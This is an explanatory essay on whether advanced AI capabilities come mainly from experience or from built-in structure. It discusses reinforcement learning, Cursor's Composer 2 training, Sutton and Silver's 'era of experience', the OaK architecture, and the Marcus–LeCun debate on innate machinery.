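# Learning from experience versus built-in capability in advanced AI systems

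## What counts as built in and what counts as learned

Researchers disagree about where the abilities of advanced AI systems will come from. Some expect them to come mainly from experience, the data a system generates by acting in an environment and observing what follows. Others expect them to come mainly from what a system has before it gains such experience, whether engineers designed it in or the system learned it from text and other human records. The dispute grew out of the old argument about nature and nurture in the human mind, and it bears on how AI companies divide their computing power and research time.

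Built-in capability is what a system can do before it has any experience of its own, so the term means little until one specifies when the system starts. For a child, birth is a good enough starting point. An AI system has at least two possible starting points. One is when engineers finish the design, before the system has seen any data. The other is its release, by which time it has usually processed more text than any person could read.

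### The reinforcement learning loop

The standard formal account of learning from experience is reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to choose actions that bring more reward. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, describes it as a loop between the agent and an environment. The agent keeps an internal state, a running summary of what it has seen. A rule called the policy turns that state into an action. The environment sends back an observation, the agent updates its state, and the cycle repeats. The agent also receives reward, a number that measures how well it is doing. A learning algorithm, which runs more slowly than the loop, adjusts the policy to increase total reward.

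"Total" needs a definition, because a reward now and a reward much later may not be worth the same. The usual quantity is the discounted return:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … = Σ γᵗrₜ

Here rₜ is the reward at step t, and γ (gamma), the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1. Suppose a coding agent receives a reward of −1 for each of two steps spent reading files, then 10 for a working fix. With γ = 0.9 the return is −1 − 0.9 + 8.1 = 6.2, which is better than the 0 it would get by giving up at once. With γ = 0.3 the return is −1 − 0.3 + 0.9 = −0.4, so giving up is the better policy. At γ = 0 the agent counts only the immediate reward, which Murphy calls myopic. One can also read 1 − γ as the chance that the interaction ends at the next step.

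Even a system that learns entirely by trial and error has a starting point that the loop does not determine. Its initial policy might act at random, or it might be a language model that already writes competent code. The loop also does not determine which actions are available or what earns reward, and people usually decide both in advance.

### Four routes and one bug

Composer 2, a coding assistant from the code-editor company Cursor, is a convenient case because the Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how the company made it. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, covers Composer 2's successor, Composer 2.5.

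One of Cursor's test tasks comes from a real session. In a short message, a developer complained that a program had tried a job three times and succeeded on the second and third attempts, but still ended with a message that all three had failed. The developer pointed to the code and the logs and asked for a fix. The bug was in esbuild, a tool that rewrites newer code into an older form before it runs. Version 0.20.2 mishandled the keyword "using", so an error from an early attempt stayed in memory and resurfaced after a later one had worked. The logs also contained unrelated, misleading warnings.

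**The engineers' code and architecture.** An assistant can look for this fault only if someone has given it the means. Cursor's engineers supplied tools for reading and editing files, running commands, and searching the codebase and the web, along with the software that assembles each prompt (the "harness"). The assistant runs on a neural network with 1.04 trillion weights, the adjustable numbers that training changes. In *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence*, Marcus (2018) lists what the designers of any such network decide beforehand: how many layers it has, what its inputs and outputs stand for, which learning rule it follows, how fast it learns, and how many training examples it uses. Each of these is a prior, something that inclines a learner towards some answers before it sees the evidence. Marcus cites a theorem by David Wolpert to show that every learner needs priors,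 because no algorithm is best for all problems.

The harness alone can affect a model's score considerably. Cursor built Composer 2 on Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. On SWE-bench Multilingual, a public set of software tasks, Kimi K2.5 scored 65.1 in Cursor's harness, while Moonshot reported 73.0 for the same model. The difference of nearly eight points must come from the harness or the test conditions. Composer 2 scored 73.7, which is 8.6 points above Cursor's figure for Kimi K2.5 and 0.7 above Moonshot's.

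**Pretraining on human records.** In pretraining, the first training stage of a language model, the network learns to predict a very large amount of mostly human-made text and other data. Each prediction error leads to a small change in the weights. Cursor continued pretraining Kimi K2.5 on a mixture of data that was mostly code, then added a short round of supervised training on targeted coding tasks. Pretraining is the most likely source of what an assistant would need to know about esbuild, the keyword "using", and how old-style variables can outlive a single pass through a loop. People had described these things in manuals and bug reports, so engineers didn't have to enter them by hand.

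Cursor also tested whether this stage affects what later reinforcement learning can achieve. The team gave versions of a smaller model, Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B, a small, medium or large amount of extra pretraining, then put each through the same reinforcement learning run. The versions that predicted code better also earned more reward after a fixed number of steps. This is only three data points from one small model, but it suggests that the effects of pretraining and reinforcement learning do not simply add up, and that how much a system gains from experience depends on the capability it starts with.

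**Reinforcement learning before release.** Cursor next had the model attempt coding problems in environments that imitate real sessions. The model made several attempts at each problem, and the training algorithm changed its weights based on the quality of each solution. The reward covered correctness, brevity and sound engineering practice. It also included terms for communication style and a penalty for wasted effort, which was largest on easy tasks. Researchers call a reward verifiable when it comes from an automatic check, such as whether code passes a software test or an answer is correct. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, called training with such rewards "the de facto new major stage" of 2025, in a review that Willison (2025) quoted.

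For the esbuild bug, this stage probably matters most for teaching the model to compare the logs with the source before editing anything, and to drop the misleading warnings when they don't help. It also trained Composer 2 to write a summary when a long session exceeds the amount of text it can take in, and to continue from that summary. Since the final reward applied to the summaries as well as the code, the model learned which details to keep.

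On CursorBench, Cursor's own test suite, Kimi K2.5 scored 36.0 and Composer 2 scored 61.3. The difference can't be credited to experience alone, because it combines the effects of extra pretraining and reinforcement learning. Kimi K2.5 had also very likely been trained further at Moonshot after pretraining, since it could already handle Cursor's tools well enough to score 36.0. Cursor nevertheless calls it the base model, a term that normally means a language model that has only been pretrained.

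**Learning after release.** Once a developer is using the assistant, it can learn in three ways. The quickest is in-context learning, in which the assistant adapts to information in the current input without any change to its weights. For example, it reads that the project uses esbuild 0.20.2, tries a fix, sees the result and tries something else. It normally loses that knowledge when the session closes.

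Stored notes last longer. Cursor's assistant can follow "rules" and "skills", which are standing instructions kept in files outside the model. If someone adds a line about the esbuild fault to such a file, the next session can begin with the lesson in the prompt.

The remaining way for a system to learn from experience is to change its weights. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe a cycle of about five hours in which Cursor collects users' responses to the current model, converts them into reward, updates the weights, checks the new version for regressions and ships it. In a comparison that used the earlier Composer 1.5, the assistant's edits stayed in the codebase 2.28% more often and dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13%. These modest gains go to all users, and a developer's corrections do not produce a private version of the model. But when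 a company ships several versions a day, release becomes a less clear line between what is built in and what is learned.

### The same ability on both sides of the line

| Route | Source of the ability | Counting from the engineers' design | Counting from release |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Code and architecture | Engineers' decisions | Built in | Built in |
| Pretraining | Human records | Learned | Built in |
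| Reinforcement learning before release | The system's own attempts | Learned | Built in |
| Context, notes or new weights after release | Use | Learned | Learned |

The assistant knows how esbuild treats old-style variables. An engineer at Moonshot would say the model learned this, since nobody programmed it in and the untrained network lacked it. A developer who installs Cursor would say it came with the product. They agree on every fact about the system's history. But if the engineer concludes that learning is what matters in AI, and the developer concludes that good built-in capabilities are, they will seem to disagree while citing the same evidence.

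Karpathy has put pretraining on the "built in" side by comparing it to evolution. In the essay *Animals vs Ghosts*, which MarketNews reposted, he called it "our crappy evolution", a practical way to avoid starting reinforcement learning from scratch. In an interview that Willison excerpted, he said the comparison has limits because evolution produced animals, whereas imitating human data produces a different kind of intelligence with a different starting point.

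Marcus had already considered the reverse argument, that evolution is just learning on a longer timescale, and thought it weak. He argued that if "learning" covers all change over time, then rock formations are also products of learning, and the word no longer separates Locke from Plato. For Marcus, evolution is a way of building prior knowledge into an organism, so it cannot be an alternative to having that knowledge. Pretraining does the same for a model if the starting point is its release. If the starting point is the model's design, however, the comparison with evolution fails, because pretraining adjusts the weights of a single network in response to data, which is learning in the ordinary sense.

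### Nativism and empiricism

The philosophical debate between empiricists and nativists has involved similar confusions. Empiricists hold that minds get nearly all their knowledge through general learning. John Locke, the best-known early modern empiricist, compared the mind to white paper on which experience writes. Nativists hold that minds begin with much specific knowledge. The linguist Noam Chomsky, the leading modern nativist, argued that children could not acquire language as they do without an innate "language acquisition device".

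Marcus, a psychologist on the nativist side, points out that Chomsky's language acquisition device is a mechanism for learning, so nativists accept innate learning mechanisms. Empiricists do too. Buckner (2023), in *From Deep Learning to Rational Machines*, notes that when Locke compared the mind to blank paper, he meant only that it has no innate ideas, and he took memory and other faculties for granted. According to Buckner, the two camps disagree about how specialised the innate equipment is. A mechanism in a frog that only flies can trigger, and that only darts the tongue, is highly specialised, while a memory that can store any experience is general.

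Marcus writes cognition as a function, cognition = f(a, r, k, e), where a is innate algorithms, r is innate formats of representation, k is innate knowledge and e is experience. In a true blank slate, r and k would be zero and a would be close to zero. Marcus places the neural network pioneer Yann LeCun, his opponent in a 2017 debate at New York University, near that extreme. Buckner objects that this description fits behaviourism, an outlier among empiricist theories, and that almost no empiricist has believed the mind has so little structure.

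Buckner's reading fits the design of language models fairly well, since they rely on general learning procedures and a few general-purpose parts. But at release they already hold an enormous amount of specific knowledge, as a nativist would expect of a newborn. Whether the empiricist or the nativist label applies therefore depends on whether the starting point is set before training or at release.

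The boundary of "experience" is also unclear. *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, a 2025 essay by the reinforcement learning researchers Silver and Sutton, predicts that agents will learn mostly from experience. But they acknowledge in a footnote that experience and human data "are not exact opposites". They give the example of a dog, which learns entirely from experience, including its interactions with people. A developer's irritated reply to a coding assistant's bad fix is likewise both human data and experience. A programming manual in the pretraining data is only human data, but if the assistant looks up the same manual during a session, the text also becomes experience, because the assistant observes it as a result of its own action.

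In another footnote, Silver and Sutton say that adaptation can happen "by any means", including changes to the weights and adjustment in context. By that definition, the assistant learns whenever it reads an error message and changes its approach. If learning means only lasting changes to the weights, most assistants stop learning when they are released.

### Three separate questions

A company's accounts could in principle show how much of its training effort goes into trial and error. The rise of training with verifiable rewards in 2025 is evidence about this share. Silver and Sutton's rough chart of AI's history plots the share of the whole field's effort and computation that goes into reinforcement learning. Even a very large share would not show that a system's abilities came from experience, because the training might mostly draw out what pretraining had already supplied.

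Finding out what caused the resulting abilities requires comparisons that change one route and hold the others fixed, as Cursor did for pretraining with the smaller Qwen model. Before-and-after scores such as 36.0 and 61.3 cannot identify the cause.

Researchers use the term "continual learning" for learning that continues after a system is released. A company could spend nearly its whole budget on reinforcement learning and then freeze the weights permanently, while a model trained without reinforcement learning could still improve from week to week by keeping notes. Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again* describes Oak Lab, a company that Sutton and his former student Khurram Javed founded to build agents that learn continuously from their own experience. If they succeed, their agents would keep learning after release, but that would not show how much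 of an agent's skill came from what it knew on its first day.

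## The view that experience will become the main source of ability

The best-known advocates of learning from experience are Richard Sutton and David Silver. Sutton, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta, shared the 2024 Turing Award for founding modern reinforcement learning. Silver, his former student, led work at Google DeepMind on AlphaGo and AlphaZero, programs that play board games better than any person. In 2026 each started a company to pursue the idea.

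### The Bitter Lesson

*The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) reviews 70 years of AI research and concludes that general methods that exploit computing power beat, by a large margin, programs into which researchers wrote their own knowledge of a subject. Sutton attributes this to the falling price of computation. If the computing power a dollar buys doubles every 18 months, it grows fourfold over a three-year project, and clever hand-coding may well improve a program by more than that. Over fifteen years it grows about a thousandfold, a gain that hand-coding can't match.

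Sutton's examples were chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. In chess, massive search on special hardware beat programs built around human strategy. In vision, networks that learned their own image processing outperformed earlier systems that researchers had programmed to look for edges. Sutton returned to that case in a May 2026 lecture at MIT, covered in The Tech's *Richard Sutton talks vision for superintelligence in Dertouzos Lecture on May 13* (2026). He said that building in knowledge satisfies the person who does it, but that progress made that way levels off.

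Sutton says this view isn't an attack on prior knowledge, though many readers take it as one. In his 2026 interview with Sequoia Capital, he said that prior knowledge and learning "should be friends", since whatever an agent learns today is its prior knowledge tomorrow. He said they have been enemies in practice because researchers who were fond of existing knowledge wanted it to win and played down learning. He expects future engineers to copy a trained robot and let the copy carry on learning, so no robot has to start from nothing. He objects to people putting in knowledge of particular subjects by hand, but not to elaborate learning algorithms, as long as they improve with more computation.

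Sutton's historical argument doesn't fully support learning from experience. The chess programs won mainly by search, and the speech and vision systems learned from recordings and photographs that people had collected and often labelled. Of his four cases, only Go clearly involves a system that generated much of its own data. The history is good evidence that search and learning beat hand-coded rules, but weak evidence on whether a system's own experience beats human records. Language models, which learn from human records on a huge scale, could count as a success for the bitter lesson. Sutton grants that they partly are, though he expects the finite supply of text to hold them back.

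### From human data to experience

Silver and Sutton begin *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, a chapter for the MIT Press book *Designing an Intelligence*, with the expectation that experience will become the main source of ability. They say that developers have used, or soon will use, most of the high-quality human data that could improve a strong system. They also say that progress from such data alone is demonstrably slowing, but cite no measurement of the slowdown. They point out that human data cannot contain theorems or technologies that nobody has discovered yet.

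Human records don't contain undiscovered theorems, but this limits a system less than it seems to, because the system can combine familiar steps into a proof that nobody has written down. The system has to try the new combination to find out whether it works, because human records can't provide that test.

Silver and Sutton therefore want a source of data that improves as the agent does. A fixed method of producing artificial examples would soon produce ones that are too easy. An agent that acts for itself reaches harder problems as its skill grows, and collects data from them. Their main example is AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that started from about a hundred thousand human proofs and generated a hundred million more by interacting with a proof checker. Silver and Sutton expect agents of this kind to differ from the language models of 2025 in four ways.

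A chatbot typically handles a short exchange and carries little or nothing into the next one. Silver and Sutton imagine an agent that works in one continuous stream of experience for months or years. A health assistant, for instance, might follow someone's sleep and exercise all year, and accept worse results in one week if that improves results over the year.

Some arithmetic shows how demanding this is. In the discounted return, a reward n steps away counts for γⁿ of its face value. An assistant that makes one decision a minute makes 525,600 a year. To count a reward a year away at half its value, it needs a γ of about 0.9999987. It must also work out which of half a million decisions deserve the credit. Silver and Sutton look to value functions, which estimate the total future reward from each state. An agent can improve such an estimate at every step, using the temporal-difference method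 that Sutton published in 1988:

V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

Here V(s) is the estimate for the current state, r is the reward on the way to the next state s′, and α sets the size of the correction. The term in brackets is the difference between the old estimate and one made a step later, when the agent knows slightly more. If the agent has already learned that sound sleep tends to precede good health, it can learn from a good night without waiting until December. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that researchers still have to develop these methods for very long streams.

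**Grounded actions and observations.** An animal communicates through the same muscles and senses it uses for everything else, whereas early language models could only exchange text with a person. Some agents can already do more, such as run code or operate a computer through its ordinary screen. Silver and Sutton expect later agents to control telescopes and laboratory robots.

**Grounded rewards** are the feature that matters most to the argument. They come from an action's effects in the environment, such as an exam result, a resting heart rate or the measured strength of a new material. Developers often train language models on human prejudgement instead, where an expert rates an answer before anyone has acted on it. The model then can't learn a strategy better than the rater can recognise.

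People can still supply grounded rewards. Someone who eats a cake and reports on it gives a grounded reward, while an expert who only reads the recipe and scores it is prejudging. Grounded reward overlaps with verifiable reward. A software test that runs the agent's code gives both, but the eater's report is only grounded, because no automatic check could produce it. By this definition, Cursor's rewards are already partly grounded when it derives them from users' responses. Silver and Sutton suggest that a neural network could choose and combine such signals to suit each user's goals.

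Language models learned to reason largely by imitating human reasoning, and Silver and Sutton doubt that human language is the best medium for thought. They argue that an agent trained on the thinking of 5,000 years ago might explain a physical problem in terms of spirits, while one trained on the thinking of 300 years ago would use Newton's mechanics. People moved past each set of ideas by testing them against the world. An agent could do the same with a world model, a learned predictor of the results of its actions, and could also use the model to plan. The example supports the need for experiments more than the need for non-human thought, because the people who overturned those theories were thinking in human languages.

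Reinforcement learning had famous successes before language models, and Silver and Sutton explain why it then became less prominent. Its agents were trained in games and simulators, which are closed problems with exact rewards, and never progressed to open-ended tasks. Human data made a wider range of tasks possible, but agents trained on it lost the ability to discover things for themselves. Silver and Sutton want to combine the breadth of human data with reinforcement learning's capacity for discovery. They also accept that learning from physical experience can only go so fast, because even a highly capable agent has to wait for the results of a drug trial it designed.

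In 2025 they believed that existing technology, with well-chosen algorithms, was a strong enough foundation. Sutton has since sounded less satisfied. In *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab*, Constantin (2026) quotes him calling current deep-learning methods "weak and inefficient" and saying they need "fundamentally new ideas".

### Whether reward is enough

In the 2021 paper "Reward is enough", Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Sutton argued that maximising a single reward could make an agent broadly capable, because a simple goal in a complicated environment can require many skills. A squirrel that maximises the food it eats has to recognise nuts, remember where it buried them, climb and deal with rivals. It needs no separate reward for memory or balance. The researchers conjectured that a powerful enough learner in a rich enough environment would acquire perception,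 language and social intelligence in the same way.

The hypothesis leaves open how long this would take. An agent that starts with no skills may almost never earn a reward, leaving it almost nothing to learn from. The hypothesis also allows for human help, since Silver and Sutton say that the environment may contain people and the reward may include their feedback.

The main published objection is to using a single number as the reward. In "Scalar reward is not enough" (2022), Peter Vamplew and colleagues replied that animals and people pursue several goals at once, and that one number can't always represent them. Suppose a delivery robot's reward is the number of parcels delivered minus c times the number of injuries caused. If c is 1,000, a plan that delivers 1,001 extra parcels but causes one extra injury scores higher than the safe plan. Raising c only raises the number of extra parcels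 needed to outweigh an injury. If there is no upper limit on parcels, no value of c can always put safety first and count parcels only between equally safe plans. Vamplew and colleagues proposed a separate reward for each objective, and warned that a single reward carries unacceptable risks of unsafe behaviour.

In a 2025 talk, according to notes by the blogger galtay, Sutton again presented the "reward hypothesis", the claim that maximising the expected sum of one reward signal captures everything we mean by goals. A defender could add that an agent must eventually choose one action, so it has to weigh its objectives somehow. But the dispute is mostly about which goals a designer can express. An agent with several rewards would still be learning from experience, so the wider view about experience could be correct even if Vamplew and colleagues are right.

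### A world too big to learn in advance

Sutton and his co-founder Khurram Javed separately argue that a system should keep learning from experience after it leaves the laboratory, which the arguments so far don't establish. They base this on what they call the big world hypothesis, that the world is far more complex than any agent in it. Their simplest reason is that the world contains other agents, and two equally complex minds can't hold complete models of each other, let alone of everything else.

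An agent must therefore rely on approximations, and the best approximation depends on where it is. Suppose a robot can store only one number for how long doors take to open. Doors take 2 seconds in one building and 10 in another. If the robot spends equal time in both and its number is fixed, the best compromise is 6, which is wrong by 4 seconds in both buildings. A robot that keeps adjusting its number will be nearly right after a few doors in either building. Continual learning helps here even though neither building changes, because the robot can't store both numbers.

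A bigger memory would solve the problem for two buildings, which raises the question of whether large enough models could outgrow the need to keep learning. In *The Need for a Big World Simulator*, Kumar, Lewandowski and colleagues (2024) start from a small agent that cannot store everything and so must choose what to take in, keep and discard. They criticize existing artificial test environments for changing in unnatural ways and failing to capture this problem. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (2025) drops the assumption that someone has imposed a limit on the agent, and instead treats the agent as a small program running inside a universal computer that also runs its world. It proves that such an agent, whatever its capacity, is equivalent to one facing an environment with infinitely many states that it can only partly observe, so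 in this setting extra capacity never makes the agent as big as its world.

The proof concerns an idealised computer and doesn't show how much a real system loses by freezing its weights. A language model with frozen weights could also cope with the doors by noting in its context that this building's doors take 10 seconds. The big world hypothesis therefore gives an agent a strong reason to keep adapting, but a weaker reason to keep changing its weights. Javed replies that context helps but isn't enough for deep changes. He cites people who lose proprioception, the internal sense of where the body is. They cannot walk at first, but over two or three years they can relearn by watching their feet. He thinks an AI system should be able to replace something equally basic.

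Sutton and Javed also use the hypothesis to argue against synthetic data, the artificial examples that AI companies generate to supplement human text. Sutton calls reliance on it "a big mistake". He says that a program that generates a world is small, so the world it generates is small too and will leave out details such as the wear in a particular robot's motors or another person's thoughts. Javed adds that people have to decide which artificial data is good. To train a drone to navigate by echoes, as a bat does, a company would first need experts who understood the problem well enough to simulate it.

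Their interviewer objected that some self-driving car companies train mostly in simulation and do well. Javed answered that large teams of engineers had built those simulators and fixed them whenever they failed to match real roads. He would rather have the agent learn its own simulator and correct it from experience. His answer implies that simulation can work when someone will pay for it, so the argument is about cost and about the many tasks for which nobody will build a simulator. Javed's point about human judges is also weaker in mathematics and programming, where an automatic checker can sort good examples from bad.

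### The OaK architecture

Sutton's proposal for an agent that could cope with a big world, OaK (short for "options and knowledge"), grew out of *The Alberta Plan for AI Research* (2022), a research programme he wrote with Mike Bowling and Patrick Pilarski. They wanted all learning to rest on the ordinary signals that pass between agent and environment, with no special training sets or human assistance. They accepted that human input can improve a system, but gave it no priority because methods that rely on it typically don't scale with computation.

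Sutton's OaK architecture is stricter than the position he took with Silver. Its design should contain nothing specific to any world, and its knowledge should grow while it runs, with no separate training phase. The Decoder's *Richard Sutton says the AI industry has lost its way* reports his complaint that today's models get their knowledge at "design time". He treats everything before release as design time, so pretraining counts as built-in capability.

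According to Amii's *The OaK Architecture* (2025), the agent builds up its abstractions in five steps. A baby playing with a rattle can illustrate these steps, and Sutton showed a video at MIT of a baby going from toy to toy.

1. **Feature.** The agent constructs a new signal out of those it already has, such as one that switches on whenever the rattle sounds. It ranks its features and works on the most promising.
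2. **Subproblem.** It sets itself the task of making that feature switch on again. No engineer has listed these tasks beforehand.
3. **Option.** By trial and error it learns a way to do it. An option is a policy together with a stopping condition, here reaching, grasping and shaking until the sound comes.
4. **Model.** It learns to predict what follows from the option, meaning the state it will be in when the option ends and the reward it will have collected by then. These predictions are the "knowledge" in the name.
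5. **Planning.** It uses the models to compare sequences of options before trying them.

Planning with options has a standard mathematical form:

V(s) = maxₒ [R(s,o) + Σ P(s′|s,o) V(s′)]

For each option o, R is the reward the agent expects while the option runs. P is the probability that the option ends in state s′, reduced by discounting for the time it takes, and the sum runs over all the states where it might end. The agent picks the option with the highest total. Planning with options lets a single step of calculation cover hours of behaviour. Sutton's example is a flight from one city to another. Nobody could plan the trip muscle by muscle, but it takes only a handful of options, such as getting to the airport and boarding. Solved subproblems also provide material for new features, so the agent can go on to more abstract subproblems.

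Much of this doesn't work yet. In the 2025 talk, Sutton graded the parts of OaK himself, from "seems done" to "lots of ideas, but no specific proposal". At MIT he said he had no large-scale example to show, mainly because continual learning isn't yet reliable. The Tech also reports that researchers still have to find out how an agent can generate good new features from old ones. The lack of reliable continual learning is serious because every component of OaK is supposed to learn all the time. A conventional network that does so may overwrite what it knew (catastrophic forgetting) or gradually lose its ability to learn anything new (loss of plasticity).

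Sutton considers forgetting "totally curable". He would give every weight its own step size, the number that sets how much one example can change it, and have the system learn those step sizes too. Most step sizes would become tiny, which would protect old knowledge, while a few weights stayed free to change. To preserve plasticity, he would keep adding new units with random weights, as he and colleagues did in an algorithm called continual backprop. Javed doubts that anyone could simply add these methods to an existing language model, because the model would have to learn its step sizes from the beginning of training.

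Sutton told Sequoia Capital that he hopes to have much better continual deep learning "in the next couple years". That would complete only the second of the Alberta Plan's twelve steps, not OaK as a whole, although he thinks this step is almost the most important because it unlocks the others. He also says the field has needed continual learning for 40 years.

### Oak Lab and Ineffable Intelligence

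Sutton and Javed announced Oak Lab in July 2026, when they left Keen Technologies, game programmer John Carmack's AI company. Their long-term goal is an agent with a trillion weights that learns and plans on 20 watts, roughly what a human brain uses. BetaKit's *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab* reports that Oak Lab's algorithms learn without storing or replaying data, so they have to learn from each piece of experience as it arrives.

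Javed admits that the 20-watt goal is impossible today, since holding a trillion weights in memory would probably take more power than that. He thinks it could be feasible in five to ten years. Sutton supports this estimate by calculating that if efficiency doubles every 18 months, it will improve a hundredfold in ten years, so a system that needs 2,000 watts now would need 20 then. Over five years, the same rate gives only about a tenfold gain, and better algorithms would have to supply the rest.

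Silver's company, Ineffable Intelligence, has far more money. Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds 6 "cofounders," hiring from Google DeepMind and InstaDeep*, reports that the London start-up raised $1.1 billion in April at a valuation of $5 billion, in what was then Europe's largest seed round. By September, six more people had joined with the title of cofounder, and Ineffable confirmed the hires. Four came from DeepMind, and three of them had worked with Silver on AlphaStar, which beat top players at the video game StarCraft II. The company was about five months old when it raised the money, so its investors were presumably betting on Silver's record, much of which comes from games with exact rules and a clear winner.

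Oak Lab plans to stay small, with perhaps a few handfuls of staff at first. Javed warns that its systems will almost certainly perform worse than existing ones before they perform better. He says this is why large companies with products to sell can't follow the same path. Poor early results from Oak Lab would therefore be only weak evidence against the idea.

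## The view that advanced systems need more built-in structure

Marcus wants engineers to build more knowledge into a system's design, whereas Sutton wants them to leave out knowledge of particular subjects. Marcus would start with basic concepts such as object, place and cause, which he thinks make other learning possible. He counts only what engineers design into a system as built in, so whatever a language model absorbs in pretraining counts as learned.

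### The New York University debate

Marcus debated this in October 2017 with LeCun, then at Facebook's AI laboratory. In its announcement of the event, *Does Artificial Intelligence Need More Innate Machinery?*, the NYU Center for Mind, Brain and Consciousness described the disagreement as one of degree. LeCun's side expected general mechanisms for learning from the environment to matter most, while Marcus's side expected systems to stay limited without much more innate machinery for particular domains.

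By "innate", Marcus means acquired independently of learning. At the debate he proposed ten candidates, drawn from his 2001 book *The Algebraic Mind* and from the work of the developmental psychologist Elizabeth Spelke:

- representations of objects
- structured, algebraic representations, which keep "dog bites man" distinct from "man bites dog"
- operations over variables, meaning rules that apply whatever value is put in
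- a distinction between types and tokens, such as dogs in general and this dog
- a capacity to represent sets, locations, paths, trajectories, obstacles and enduring individuals
- the affordances of objects, or what one can do with them
- spatiotemporal contiguity, the idea that things are connected in space and time
- causality
- translational invariance, which makes a cup in the corner of an image the same thing as a cup in the middle
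- a capacity for cost-benefit analysis

Marcus later thought the list of ten was too short because it left out time and perhaps other people's intentions. When the moderator, the philosopher David Chalmers, asked LeCun about the list, LeCun answered that none of the ten items had to be innate.

*The Algebraic Mind* shows why Marcus cares about variables with the example of a simple neural network trained to copy four-digit binary numbers. Every training example is even, so it ends in 0. Most people shown these examples and then given 1111 would answer 1111, because they have grasped the rule "output equals input". The network tends to answer 1110, because each output digit has its own weights and the correct last digit was always 0 in training. It has learned each digit separately, whereas a system with variables would have learned one rule for all of them.

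LeCun explained his position more fully four months later, in a discussion with the Stanford linguist Christopher Manning. See (2018), who moderated it, reports that Manning called built-in structure a "necessary good" and LeCun called it a "necessary evil". LeCun objected that a designer's assumptions are always wrong for some of the data and may soon be obsolete. He said that a network without them would work just as well but take longer to train. He added that the brain has no innate convolution (the image-processing structure he is known for) and still learns to detect edges.

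LeCun thinks built-in structure saves training time, while Marcus thinks many abilities are out of practical reach without it. If LeCun is right, a less structured system should catch up given enough data and computation. Marcus criticized AlphaZero on the grounds that its designers had supplied more structure than they acknowledged. He admits that his positive case for built-in structure is weaker, because he knows of no systematic search for the kinds of innate knowledge that help across many problems.

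### Learning from a few examples

"Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People" (2017), by Brenden Lake, Tomer Ullman, Joshua Tenenbaum and Samuel Gershman, makes the best-known case for giving systems a richer starting point. One of its examples is Frostbite, an Atari game in which the player builds an igloo while jumping between ice floes. DeepMind's deep Q-network, a reinforcement learner that saw only the screen and the score, trained on about 924 hours of play. It scored less than a tenth as much as a professional game tester who had practised for about two hours.

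Lake and colleagues attribute the difference to the knowledge and abilities a person brings to the game. New players can use intuitive physics to recognise that an ice floe is solid and will keep moving in the same direction, and intuitive psychology to infer that a creature heading towards them may be chasing them. They can also combine ideas such as "igloo", "enter" and "before I freeze" into a plan that nobody has taught them. A person can take on a new goal at once, such as finishing with the lowest possible score, whereas the network would need retraining.

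Their other main example is handwriting. Lake, Ruslan Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum had built a program that treats a written character as a sequence of pen strokes. The designers supplied the idea of strokes, and the program learned from thirty alphabets how strokes usually look and join. Given one example of an unfamiliar character, it then had to find the same character among twenty. It was wrong 3.3% of the time, compared with 4.5% for people. One example was enough because the program only had to work out which familiar parts went together, and in what order.

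These results support the case for a rich starting point but are weaker evidence about its origin. Marcus notes that Lake and colleagues deliberately avoid claiming that their ingredients are innate. The game tester had decades of experience before playing Frostbite, so the comparison shows how much a person knows at the start of a game rather than at birth. A long enough pretraining stage might give an AI system the same starting point.

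### Chollet's measure of intelligence

In "On the Measure of Intelligence" (2019), François Chollet, then a software engineer at Google, argued that skill at a task is a poor measure of a system's intelligence, because a developer can produce that skill with either built-in knowledge (priors) or data. A machine that has been given a chess strategy by a programmer, or has played a hundred million games, may play well and still be unable to learn anything else.

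Chollet therefore defined intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skill. Without its weighting terms, his formula amounts to this:

intelligence ≈ average over tasks of [generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)]

"Priors" is the share of a task's shortest solution that the system contains at the start. "Experience" is the relevant new information it receives while learning. "Generalisation difficulty" is the share of the solution that the training examples do not supply. A system's score is the difficulty divided by the sum of its priors and experience. Suppose two systems reach the same skill on a task with a difficulty of 0.6. The first began with half the solution and needed 0.1 of experience, so it scores 0.6 ÷ 0.6 = 1. The second began with a tenth of the solution and needed 0.2 of experience, so it scores 0.6 ÷ 0.3 = 2. Nobody can calculate these quantities exactly, because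 no general method finds the shortest solution to a problem, but the formula shows that a fair test must control for priors, experience and generalisation difficulty.

Chollet's argument only partly supports nativists, because his formula counts built-in knowledge of a task's solution against a system, just as it counts training data. A good general learning method doesn't count against the system, since it contains none of the solution. He therefore proposes giving every test-taker the same modest priors, close to those people have: objects and simple physics, agents with goals, counting, and basic geometry. He built a puzzle test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), on that principle.

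### What convolution buys

Image recognition offers an unusually clean test of how far data can replace a prior. A grey image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 50,176 numbers. A layer that connected every input pixel to every point of an output the same size would need 50,176² weights, about 2.5 billion. A convolutional layer instead slides one small filter across the image. With a filter of 3 by 3, the output at position (i, j) is

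y(i, j) = Σ w(a, b) · x(i + a, j + b)

where x is the image, w is the filter, and a and b each run from −1 to 1. The layer has nine weights and uses the same nine everywhere.

Translation symmetry follows directly. If the picture moves u pixels along, the new image is x′(i, j) = x(i − u, j), and the output becomes Σ w(a, b) · x(i + a − u, j + b), which equals y(i − u, j). Apart from effects at the edges, this is the old output moved by the same distance. A filter that detects a cat's ear on the left of a picture will also detect it on the right, even if every ear in the training data was on the left. The four-digit copying network lacked this kind of sharing between positions.

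The vision transformer, which Alexey Dosovitskiy and colleagues described in "An Image Is Worth 16x16 Words" (2020), drops most of this structure. It cuts the same image into 196 square patches and turns each into a list of numbers. In every layer, a mechanism called attention lets each patch draw information from any other. Before training, the network has no information about which patches are neighbours. It keeps a few priors, since it processes every patch with the same weights and a person chose the patch size.

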